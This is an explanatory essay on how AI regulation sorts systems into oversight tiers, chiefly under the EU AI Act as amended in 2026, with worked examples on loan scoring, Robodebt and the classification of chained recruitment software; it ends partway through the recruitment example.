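# When AI systems straddle the categories used to tier oversight

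## How oversight tiers work and how a system can straddle them

An oversight tier is a class of AI systems that carries a fixed set of duties, such as testing, record-keeping or inspection by an outside body. Laws, AI companies' safety policies and engineering standards all use tiers, so that a spam filter does not have to pass the same checks as software that guides a surgical robot. A system straddles tiers when it fits more than one, fits none clearly, or moves between them over its life, and it is then unclear which duties apply.

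A tier scheme has three parts. The trigger is the property that decides a system's tier. The cut-off is the value or description that separates one tier from the next, and a scheme may have several. The duties are what the people responsible for a system in a given tier must do. The European Union's AI Act (2024, amended 2026) provides a simple example in its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The trigger is the amount of computation used in training, and the cut-off is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above that figure, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Below it, the provider usually has only some paperwork to do.

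A trigger is a proxy for risk, something easier to observe that lawmakers expect to rise and fall with it. The amended AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and nobody can measure either directly before a system is in use.

### What a trigger can be

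The most basic trigger is how developers built the system. The AI Act's rules for systems cover only an "AI system", roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Those rules don't apply to any other program, however sensitive its use. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also sorts AI systems by how developers built them. A new annex has separate codes for expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents, and an outside assessor may examine only the types for which it holds a designation.

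The example above uses a compute threshold, which is a cut-off based on the amount of compute used to train a model. This kind of threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure from its own records, often before training has finished. Under the Act, the two weeks can therefore start as soon as it becomes known that a model will cross the threshold.

Measured capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about. Under the Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. Compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does, and the Commission can decide to place a model below that figure in the upper tier. Frontier laboratories' safety policies use similar cut-offs, known as capability thresholds.

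When a system's tier depends on its intended use, its internal design doesn't affect the tier. Under the AI Act, the same ranking software is high-risk if its provider sells it to recruiters for sorting CVs, but not if the provider sells it for sorting recipes. The classification depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

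Regulators can also sort systems by what happens when they fail. The Act does this through safety components, which are parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Since the amendments, software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its malfunction would endanger health and safety. Scheduling software that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore not count, unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. Software safety standards use a similar idea in their integrity levels, which set how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function.

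### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act uses all five triggers, so it is a useful guide to what follows. *AI Act* (2025), an overview by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, which in effect creates two parallel sets of tiers.

The strictest tier for systems is prohibition. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to fill recognition databases. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendments, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

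The next tier is high-risk, and a system can enter it by two routes. The product route is based on Annex I of the Act, which lists product-safety laws on things like toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass a third-party assessment. The use route requires no physical product. It applies to systems meant for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. These systems are high-risk unless they qualify for the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts systems that do only a minor task.

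Most of the resulting duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design, allow for human oversight, sign a declaration that the system conforms to the rules and keep that declaration for ten years. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. Under the product route, the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to vehicles, aircraft or, since the amendments, machinery. Instead, the Commission works them into those sectors' own rules. A learned safety function in a lift and a similar one in a factory machine can therefore have the same label but be subject to different rules.

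The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Everything else is minimal-risk, and the Act places almost no requirements on it.

The second set of tiers, for general-purpose models, has fewer levels. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the tier to which the 10²⁵ threshold applies, also have the heavier duties described earlier. These rules apply to the model, whereas the high-risk rules apply to the finished system, and a different company may be responsible for each.

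One system can carry several of these labels at once. A program that infers shoppers' moods from their faces is high-risk because emotion recognition is on the Annex III list. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act apply in addition to the high-risk duties, so the shop, as deployer, must also tell the people in front of the camera that the program is in use. If the program runs on a general-purpose model, the model's provider has obligations of its own. And if the shop turns the camera on its staff, the use falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

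Several labels can apply at once without causing a problem, since the parties owe all the duties that apply. Difficulty arises when tiers exclude each other, as with high-risk and non-high-risk systems, or models with and without systemic risk.

The Act's rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
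| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, use route (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, product route (Annex I) |

The last two dates are the amended ones. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for the use route and 2 August 2027 for the product route. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that should supervise and assess high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules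 begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The high-risk tier, where most classification disputes arise, has no enforcement record yet. Arguments about which systems belong in it rest on the wording of the EU AI Act and on the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments on that draft until 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's page *AI Act*.

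### Four ways of straddling

A tier scheme works smoothly when there is one thing to classify, it has a single value on the trigger, somebody can establish that value, and the value does not change. Each condition can fail, and each failure produces a different kind of straddling system.

The first condition fails when a system's parts belong to different tiers. A recruitment agent might combine a step that only converts CVs to a standard format, which could be exempt on its own, with a step that ranks the applicants, which is high-risk. It is then unclear whether to classify the parts or the whole. Under the Commission's draft, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reads it, an agentic system cannot use the Article 6(3) filter unless the combined system qualifies, even if individual elements would. Hybrid systems raise the same question because they combine deterministic components, which follow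 rules that people wrote, with learned components, whose behaviour developers fitted to data.

When oversight tiers depend on how a system is used, a system with many uses can fall into several tiers at once. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem and screen job applicants without any change to its code. Regulators have to decide which use counts, and whether to judge that by the provider's description of the product or by what customers do with it.

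Sometimes a system has a single value on the relevant measure, but nobody knows it precisely enough to assign a tier. A developer that estimates its training run at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, give or take 20%, cannot tell whether it is above or below 10²⁵. Test scores can be too imprecise in the same way. Verbal cut-offs such as "significant risk of harm" are also imprecise, and better measurement won't give them an exact boundary.

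Finally, a system can change after its assessment. A hospital triage model might pass in March, be retrained on new patient records, and make different mistakes by June. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system itself may not need to change much. The European Commission notes that a customer who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations.

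These kinds of straddling overlap in practice. A platform for building AI agents can have parts in different tiers, serve hundreds of uses and receive a new underlying model every few months. It still helps to distinguish the kinds, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, better measurement helps a developer whose model is near a compute threshold, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which use should determine the tier of a chatbot that both writes poems and conducts job interviews.

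### The cost of the wrong tier

Under-classification, which places a system in a lower tier than its risk warrants, harms different people than over-classification, which places it in a higher one.

Under-classification mainly harms the people whom the system affects. If a program that rejects job applicants is wrongly placed below the high-risk tier, its provider saves money on risk management and documentation, while the applicants lose protections they may never have known they had. Competitors who classified similar products correctly are also worse off, because they bear expenses that the provider avoids. The provider can later be fined or forced to withdraw the system, but only if an authority finds the mistake.

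When a system is over-classified, its provider pays for assessments and paperwork that make nobody safer. Customers then face higher prices or never get a useful product. These fixed costs are hardest on small firms, and Paul, Weiss note that the 2026 amendments extend the simpler documentation already available to small companies to somewhat larger ones. Regulators also spend time checking harmless systems that they could have spent checking dangerous ones.

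Lawmakers have treated over-classification as a problem. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component because the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk tier beyond what the risks justified. They were judging how the text could operate, since the rules had not begun to apply, and the regulation's explanation of the change gives no count of systems in the wrong tier. A company whose system is over-classified pays to comply and can complain to legislators. Under-classification is harder to notice because it may show up only as harm, years later and spread over people who do not know that the system's tier was ever in question.

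### Why regulators use tiers anyway

Sorting AI systems into tiers takes much less work than examining each one on its merits. Checking a brochure to see whether software is sold as a CV sorter takes an afternoon, while estimating the probability and severity of every harm it might do could take a team months and still end in disagreement. Under the Commission's draft, providers make the first assessment and authorities supervise them, which further reduces the cost to the public.

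Tiers also let regulators concentrate scarce scrutiny on higher-risk systems. The European Commission holds that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. If that is right, a uniform regime would direct most of its effort at systems that pose little risk. The shortage is real, given that late national supervision and assessment arrangements helped delay the whole high-risk timetable.

The other advantage is predictability, because a company can in principle look up its tier before it writes any code, budget for the duties and design around them. The European record is weaker on this point. The Act required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. The deadlines for high-risk systems were also postponed, by sixteen months on one route and twelve on the other. Knowing the cut-off helps a company less when it does not know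 how authorities will interpret it or when it will take effect.

Even a scheme that ran on time would treat systems just either side of a cut-off very differently. A model that took 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and one that took 1.01 × 10²⁵ differ by about two per cent in compute, yet the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies only to the second. This hardly matters for systems far from any cut-off, and if most systems are, a few odd results at the edges are acceptable in exchange for early and easy classification everywhere else. The trade-off gets worse as more systems fall near the cut-offs or on both sides of them.

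## Deciding whether a part-rule, part-learned system counts as AI

A program must qualify as an "AI system" before any of the AI Act's tiers for systems can apply. The European Commission makes this the first step in its 2026 draft on high-risk classification, and notes that some automated decision-making software will not qualify. Whether a hybrid system qualifies can depend on a single component.

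### The definition, element by element

Article 3(1) of the Act sets out what counts as an AI system. It must be machine-based, its design must give it some degree of autonomy, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

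The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, divide the definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little. All software runs on machines. A program is autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself, even when someone types in the data. Adaptiveness, which means learning while in use, is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Objectives can be explicit or implicit, the list of outputs is open-ended, and the outputs need only be able to influence something. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, points out that tax calculators and rule-based spell checkers also share the generic elements.

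Whether such a system counts as AI therefore depends on the word "infers". The Commission interprets it mainly in terms of how developers built the system, which is broader than the everyday technical meaning of turning an input into a prediction. A spam filter trained on labelled emails qualifies because of that training, even if it never changes again. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that reason from facts and rules encoded by experts. It also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

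A system built on hand-written rules can therefore count as AI or not, and the guidelines are inconsistent about which ones do. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They also list sorting both as an operation that knowledge-based AI uses to reason and as a function of a database that is not AI.

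### What the Commission excludes

The guidelines describe four groups of software that may be outside the definition even though some of it infers "in a narrow manner".

| Group | Examples | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Learned approximations that speed up weather simulations; bandwidth allocation on satellites | They improve computing performance and leave the decision model alone |
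| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by hand-written rules | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match their performance |

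The general justification is that such systems have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". The Commission does not define "limited capacity", and it gives no number of parameters, list of methods or performance test that a developer could use to decide when capacity is no longer limited. The reference to adjusting output is also hard to reconcile with the definition of an AI system, which does not require adaptiveness, because self-adjustment looks much like adaptiveness.

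The Commission's reasons for excluding particular groups of systems also have problems. It treats many years of use as one sign that software does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calls this reasoning "bizarre" in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), since a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers. Read literally, the performance test would exclude a large neural network that forecast no better than an average, and the network's legal status could change if somebody devised a better simple rule.

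### The dispute over regression

The exclusion that matters most to banks and insurers is in the optimisation group, where the Commission mentions established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. An analyst usually chooses the facts, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match past cases. The Commission's sentence could mean that regression is not AI, or only that software for speeding up regression is not AI.

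Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* that a disagreement between the Commission's departments over this question delayed the guidelines. According to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), credit scores came predominantly from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. If the definition excluded all of these techniques, Annex III's entry on credit scoring would miss most of the scores that lenders were using.

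The German Association of Actuaries makes the fullest case for exclusion in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026). It argues that a regression model has no real autonomy because experts specify its equation, does not adapt because its weights stay fixed between updates, and does not infer in the relevant sense because anyone can trace each output back to the equation. It also warns that if insurers face the same duties for a transparent formula as for an opaque network, they have less reason to prefer the formula.

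The point about incentives is good, but the legal argument is weaker. The guidelines make adaptiveness optional and set a low bar for autonomy. They also place inference mainly in the building phase, when a procedure estimates a regression's weights from data. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, calls logistic regression a deterministic, rule-based model. A finished scorecard does return the same output for the same input, but it is still a learned component because nobody wrote its weights by hand.

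ICCL reads the regression sentence narrowly. It thinks the Act excludes regression only when regression helps to optimise something else, and covers it when it helps to decide who gets a benefit. Villalobos-Quesada also doubts that the Commission meant to exclude regression itself. She tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates a patient's probability of rheumatic disease from a questionnaire, and could not reach a firm answer. Its weights came from training, which suggested that it was AI, but once deployed it would apply a fixed formula that a person could work through by hand, which counted against classifying it as AI. It also matched none of the Commission's excluded examples.

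Financial authorities have asked for the exclusion to be made explicit. The insurance regulator EIOPA proposed removing generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, from the high-risk tier for life and health insurance when people supervise them, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE (2026)). A March opinion from the European Central Bank (2026) takes a similar position on credit scoring, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Neither request would be needed if regression were already clearly outside the Act. The amendments of 8 July did not change the definition, and two days later EIOPA repeated its request in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

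### Proposals for a better definition

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler argue that ambiguities in Article 3(1) make it almost impossible to separate AI from similar software, according to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024). Their "three-factor approach" treats being AI as a matter of degree, based on how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how much new know-how the system creates in operation, and how far its outputs are open to judgement instead of having one formally correct answer. A tax calculator would rate low on the last factor and a credit-scoring tool higher, even if both ran on short formulas.

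The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, responded to the Commission's consultation before the guidelines came out, and its webinar on that response discussed the three factors (University of Vienna's *Shaping AI Regulation* (2025)). The Commission kept the seven elements and adopted no weighting. It tells critics who want a sharper line that nobody should apply the definition "mechanically" and that no exhaustive list of what is in or out is possible. This approach leaves room for new technology but gives little help to a company that has to classify a product. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) found that industrial staff who tried to classify systems with an online tool also had trouble with the legal definitions.

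In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) propose using "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity to identify AI systems. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such tools may be technically simple and still have grave effects. They also warn that companies could avoid the Act by using rule-based programs that contain the results of statistical or machine learning methods.

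### One loan application, five classifications

Suppose a lender decides on ordinary consumer loans with three components. Hand-written eligibility rules reject anyone under 18 and anyone whose debt payments would exceed 40% of net income. A language model reads the applicant's payslips and extracts that income. A scorecard then estimates the probability of default by logistic regression, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. With invented weights, the scorecard might be:

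log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.6 × missed payments + 3.0 × (debt payments ÷ income) − 0.2 × years in current job

An adult applicant takes home €2,500 a month and would owe €750 a month in debt payments, including the new loan. She has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her debt ratio is 30%, so she passes the eligibility rules. Her log-odds of default are −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.9, which is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.9), or about 29%, so the lender turns her down.

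On their own, the eligibility rules are basic data processing, not AI. Whether the scorecard is AI depends on how the dispute over regression is resolved. If it is, it is also high-risk, because Annex III lists the assessment of creditworthiness. The Article 6(3) filter would not exempt it, because that filter is never available for systems that profile people.

The language model is clearly AI, but its own task is small. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) says the filter can apply to tools that translate benefit applications, or that summarise medical reports for a case handler who must also review the reports. A payslip reader might qualify on similar grounds if it were separate from the decision and an employee checked its figures.

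Together, the three components form a high-risk AI system. The lender could object that the payslip reader is the only AI in it and does merely preparatory work. Under the draft, however, a preparatory function loses its exemption when it feeds outputs that materially influence an individual case, and here the income figure goes straight into the score. (The next section deals with chains of AI components.)

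Now the lender removes the language model, and a clerk types in the €2,500. If regression is not AI, the system no longer contains any AI and the Act no longer applies, even though the applicant still has a 29% score and gets no loan.

| What the lender runs | Is it an AI system? | Position under the Act | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules alone | No | Outside | Passes |
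| Scorecard alone | Disputed | Outside or high-risk | Refused at 29% |
| Payslip reader alone | Yes | Possibly exempt from the high-risk tier | No decision |
| All three | Yes | High-risk | Refused at 29% |
| Rules and scorecard, with a clerk typing | Disputed | Outside or high-risk | Refused at 29% |

Removing the language model removes a real risk. If the model mistook a gross salary of €3,400 for net income, the applicant's score would fall to 24% and she would get a loan that she might struggle to repay. It makes sense for duties about such errors to disappear with the model. But the duties of risk management and human oversight for the scorecard would also disappear, even though the scorecard refused her in both cases, possibly because of biased data.

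A bank that adds a payslip reader to a scorecard it has used for twenty years could also bring the whole system into the high-risk tier. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) identifies this as an unresolved problem in finance, where firms struggle to tell where one system ends and another begins, and later modifications could bring old software into scope.

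Whether a system counts as AI can also depend on its history. Suppose the lender's staff copy the scorecard's weights into an ordinary points table, so that a missed payment subtracts 15 points and each year in a job adds five. Another lender arrives at the same table through a committee's judgement. Under the guidelines, basic data processing involves no modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle", so the first table may be AI while the second is not. The two programs have identical code, so inspectors would have to find out where the numbers came from to close this loophole, which Meinel and colleagues describe.

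### Does deterministic software need less oversight?

The exclusion of hand-written rules rests on the assumption that such software is easier to control. This is reasonable, because people can read a rule, test it at its boundaries and explain its result to the person affected. Engineers put deterministic guards around learned components for the same reasons. These properties should allow someone to find a mistake, but they do not guarantee that anyone will look for one or act on it.

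Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known counterexample. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data-matching to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme averaged the tax figure across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain the gap, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not respond or could not produce the records, the department could use the average to calculate a debt.

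A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights while receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight she received it. Over 13 fortnights, that becomes an apparent debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

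When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had used the rule to unlawfully assert at least A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its 2023 *Report*, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

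A law limited to AI would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging rule. The EU AI Act, for example, includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits in its high-risk list in Annex III, so Robodebt's purpose would have been covered. But people wrote the rule, and a computer carried out the division and subtraction. Recital 12 excludes that kind of program. If officials had used a learned model to predict each person's fortnightly earnings, the scheme would have been high-risk even if the model had produced fewer false debts.

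Coverage alone might not have prevented the harm, though. Australian social security law already required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The rule was simple enough for them to see the problem, but officials went ahead. An oversight tier could have added an assessment before launch by someone outside the department with the power to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, neither of which was limited to AI.

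### Rules that ignore how the software works

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. It names rules-based systems and regression as well as machine learning, so it would have covered a Canadian federal system like Australia's Robodebt.

The level of oversight depends on the decision's likely impact. Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire that covers, among other things, who is affected and how reversible the effects are. The score, as a share of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with cut-offs at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%. In the lower two levels, software may decide without direct human involvement, but in the upper two a person must make the final decision. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15%, so a system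 at 52% could drop from level three to level two and no longer need a person to make that decision. Systems can therefore still straddle these tiers, but for reasons connected to their consequences.

California chose a different cut-off. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses computation on personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making on significant matters such as jobs, housing, healthcare or lending. From 1 January 2027, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. It avoids these duties if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The regulations would not have covered Robodebt, because they bind businesses, not governments. They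 would also not cover many bank loans, because California's privacy law exempts personal information already subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

Outside the AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The refused applicant may therefore have some protection however the regression dispute is resolved, although that protection is much weaker than the AI Act's high-risk duties.

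Business groups object that rules this broad cover spreadsheets and calculators. California responded by exempting such tools by name, provided that they do not replace human decision-making. It also dropped an earlier draft's coverage of technology that only "substantially facilitates" a decision. The objection is strongest for trivial uses, where even a short assessment isn't worth the effort, and Canada's graded duties reduce that problem without removing it. It is much weaker for consequential uses. Robodebt's averaging could have been done in a spreadsheet, so a rule that exempted all spreadsheets would have exempted it.

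Under California's rule, the difficult cases depend on the people using the software rather than on the software itself. A clerk who approves 200 refusals an hour is nominally involved in every decision. To decide whether her involvement counts, a regulator would need to know what information she saw, how often she disagreed with the software's output, and what happened when she did.

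## Classifying by intended use when systems are chained or have many uses

A system can be classified as high-risk based on the use its provider intends. This works well for a product with one job, but it is harder to apply to a chain of modules that each do a small part of a job, or to a chatbot that can do hundreds of jobs. The European Commission addresses both problems in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification.

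As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines, so it is too early to say what the consultation changed. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both report that it planned to adopt them by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's latest work on the Act on 24 November, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but did not mention final guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

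### From intended purpose to tier

The provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, starting with the system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose.

The provider then compares the purpose with Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, but a system is high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses listed under them. For example, the European Commission places a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job adverts outside the list because, although the tool is connected with hiring, it doesn't recruit or select anyone.

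The same calculation can also be classified differently depending on its use. A program that compares a CV with a vacancy is high-risk if recruiters use it to draw up a shortlist, but it is outside the high-risk list if a jobseeker runs it at home to improve the CV and only the jobseeker sees the result. The Commission accepts that the jobseeker's use may affect who gets the job, but the jobseeker controls the program and the employer does not use it to select candidates.

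A system that matches a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier by meeting any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing school applications by grade level | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
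| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's marking | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

These conditions replace a general assessment of risk. A provider needs to meet only one of them, and proving that its system is harmless is neither required nor enough for an exception. The Commission interprets all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers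 expect. If it proves too narrow, the Commission can add or change conditions without a full legislative procedure.

In most of the Commission's examples, a system is exempt if it only handles information and high-risk if it judges that information. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those choices help determine who can get the job.

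That line does not always match the size of the effect. The Commission exempts a tool that checks whether an applicant's professional accreditation appears in an official register, because it returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". But a lawyer whose bar membership is "not confirmed" could miss out on a job because of a misspelt name. The exemption is reasonable only because staff follow up such results by hand. If the employer's software rejected those applicants automatically, the same check would determine the outcome of their applications.

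The condition on past decisions allows an AI system a larger role than the other conditions do. The system can compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones, and a person may change the assessment after seeing the comparison. That person must meaningfully review the case, including the original evidence, so a system that overwrites unusual decisions without this review would not qualify.

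A system that profiles people cannot be exempted through the filter. Under the definition that the Act borrows from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. The people profiled need not be the applicants. The Commission describes a tool that looks for deviations from an employer's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of its recruiters. The tool might have met the condition on past decisions, but profiling the recruiters makes it high-risk. An audit of past hiring that uses only anonymised data can stay exempt.

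In recruitment, the filter therefore applies mainly to tools that move, format or check information. Almost any tool that assesses applicants does so by processing their personal data, so it would fail the profiling test even if it met one of the four conditions.

### How the draft treats chains

Applying these steps to each module of a product may give a different result from applying them to the whole product. Under paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft, a provider must treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". Modules that would be exempt on their own lose their exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. The same applies to agentic systems, whose components coordinate and act in linked steps, if those steps together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

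Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A part that is separable, goes into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose is out of scope, so it doesn't need an exemption.

Paragraph 90 repeats the whole-system rule as a limit on the filter, but omits the condition that the linked steps must serve a high-risk purpose. It makes the filter unavailable to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read on its own, this could make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because an agent can call it. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which is about the difference between people and companies, but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75, in which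 case the condition about purpose would still apply.

### A recruitment chain with four modules

A company might sell hiring software made of four AI modules. A sorter files each document as a CV, a cover letter or a certificate. A summariser reduces each CV to half a page. A ranker scores each applicant by comparing their summary with the job description. After a recruiter chooses whom to interview, a scheduler finds a time.

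The sorter would probably be exempt on its own. The Commission exempts a similar tool that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. However, its general page about the Act gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI. The exemption and this example are consistent only if sorting documents by type is different from sorting applicants by merit.

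The scheduler would be exempt too. The European Commission describes one that matches calendars, sends reminders and passes on requests for sign language interpretation, and treats all of this as logistics. The ranker is clearly high-risk, because evaluating applicants is a listed use and the ranker does it by profiling them, which rules out the exemption. It is high-risk even though the recruiter can ignore the scores.

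The CV summariser is hard to classify because the Commission gives no example of one. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may be outside the list, and putting degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory, but "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" are high-risk. A summary can resemble either. The provider has a good case that the filter applies if the module extracts the same fields from every CV, such as employers, dates and degrees, but a module that writes that someone has "strong leadership experience" is evaluating that person.

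Many summaries would fall between these two. A module might use no praise or criticism but leave out a volunteer role as unimportant. That omission treats the role as less useful than other facts, which is the kind of judgement that disqualifies a document sorter. In the Commission's medical-report example, the case handler must also read the originals, whereas recruiters generally buy a summariser to avoid reading every CV. A provider that relied on the filter for free-text summaries would be taking a considerable risk.

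When the modules work together, the sorter feeds the summariser, which feeds the ranker. All three contribute to the scores, so they form one high-risk system. The scheduler is more likely to stay exempt, because it acts after the recruiter's choice and sends nothing back to the ranker. That would change if the company set it to invite the ten highest scorers automatically, because it would then be carrying out the selection.

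Now the company replaces the ranker with a fixed rule. An applicant gets three points for a relevant degree, one for each full year of relevant experience up to five, and two for a language certificate. Everyone with at least seven points gets an interview. People wrote this rule, so on its own it would not be AI.

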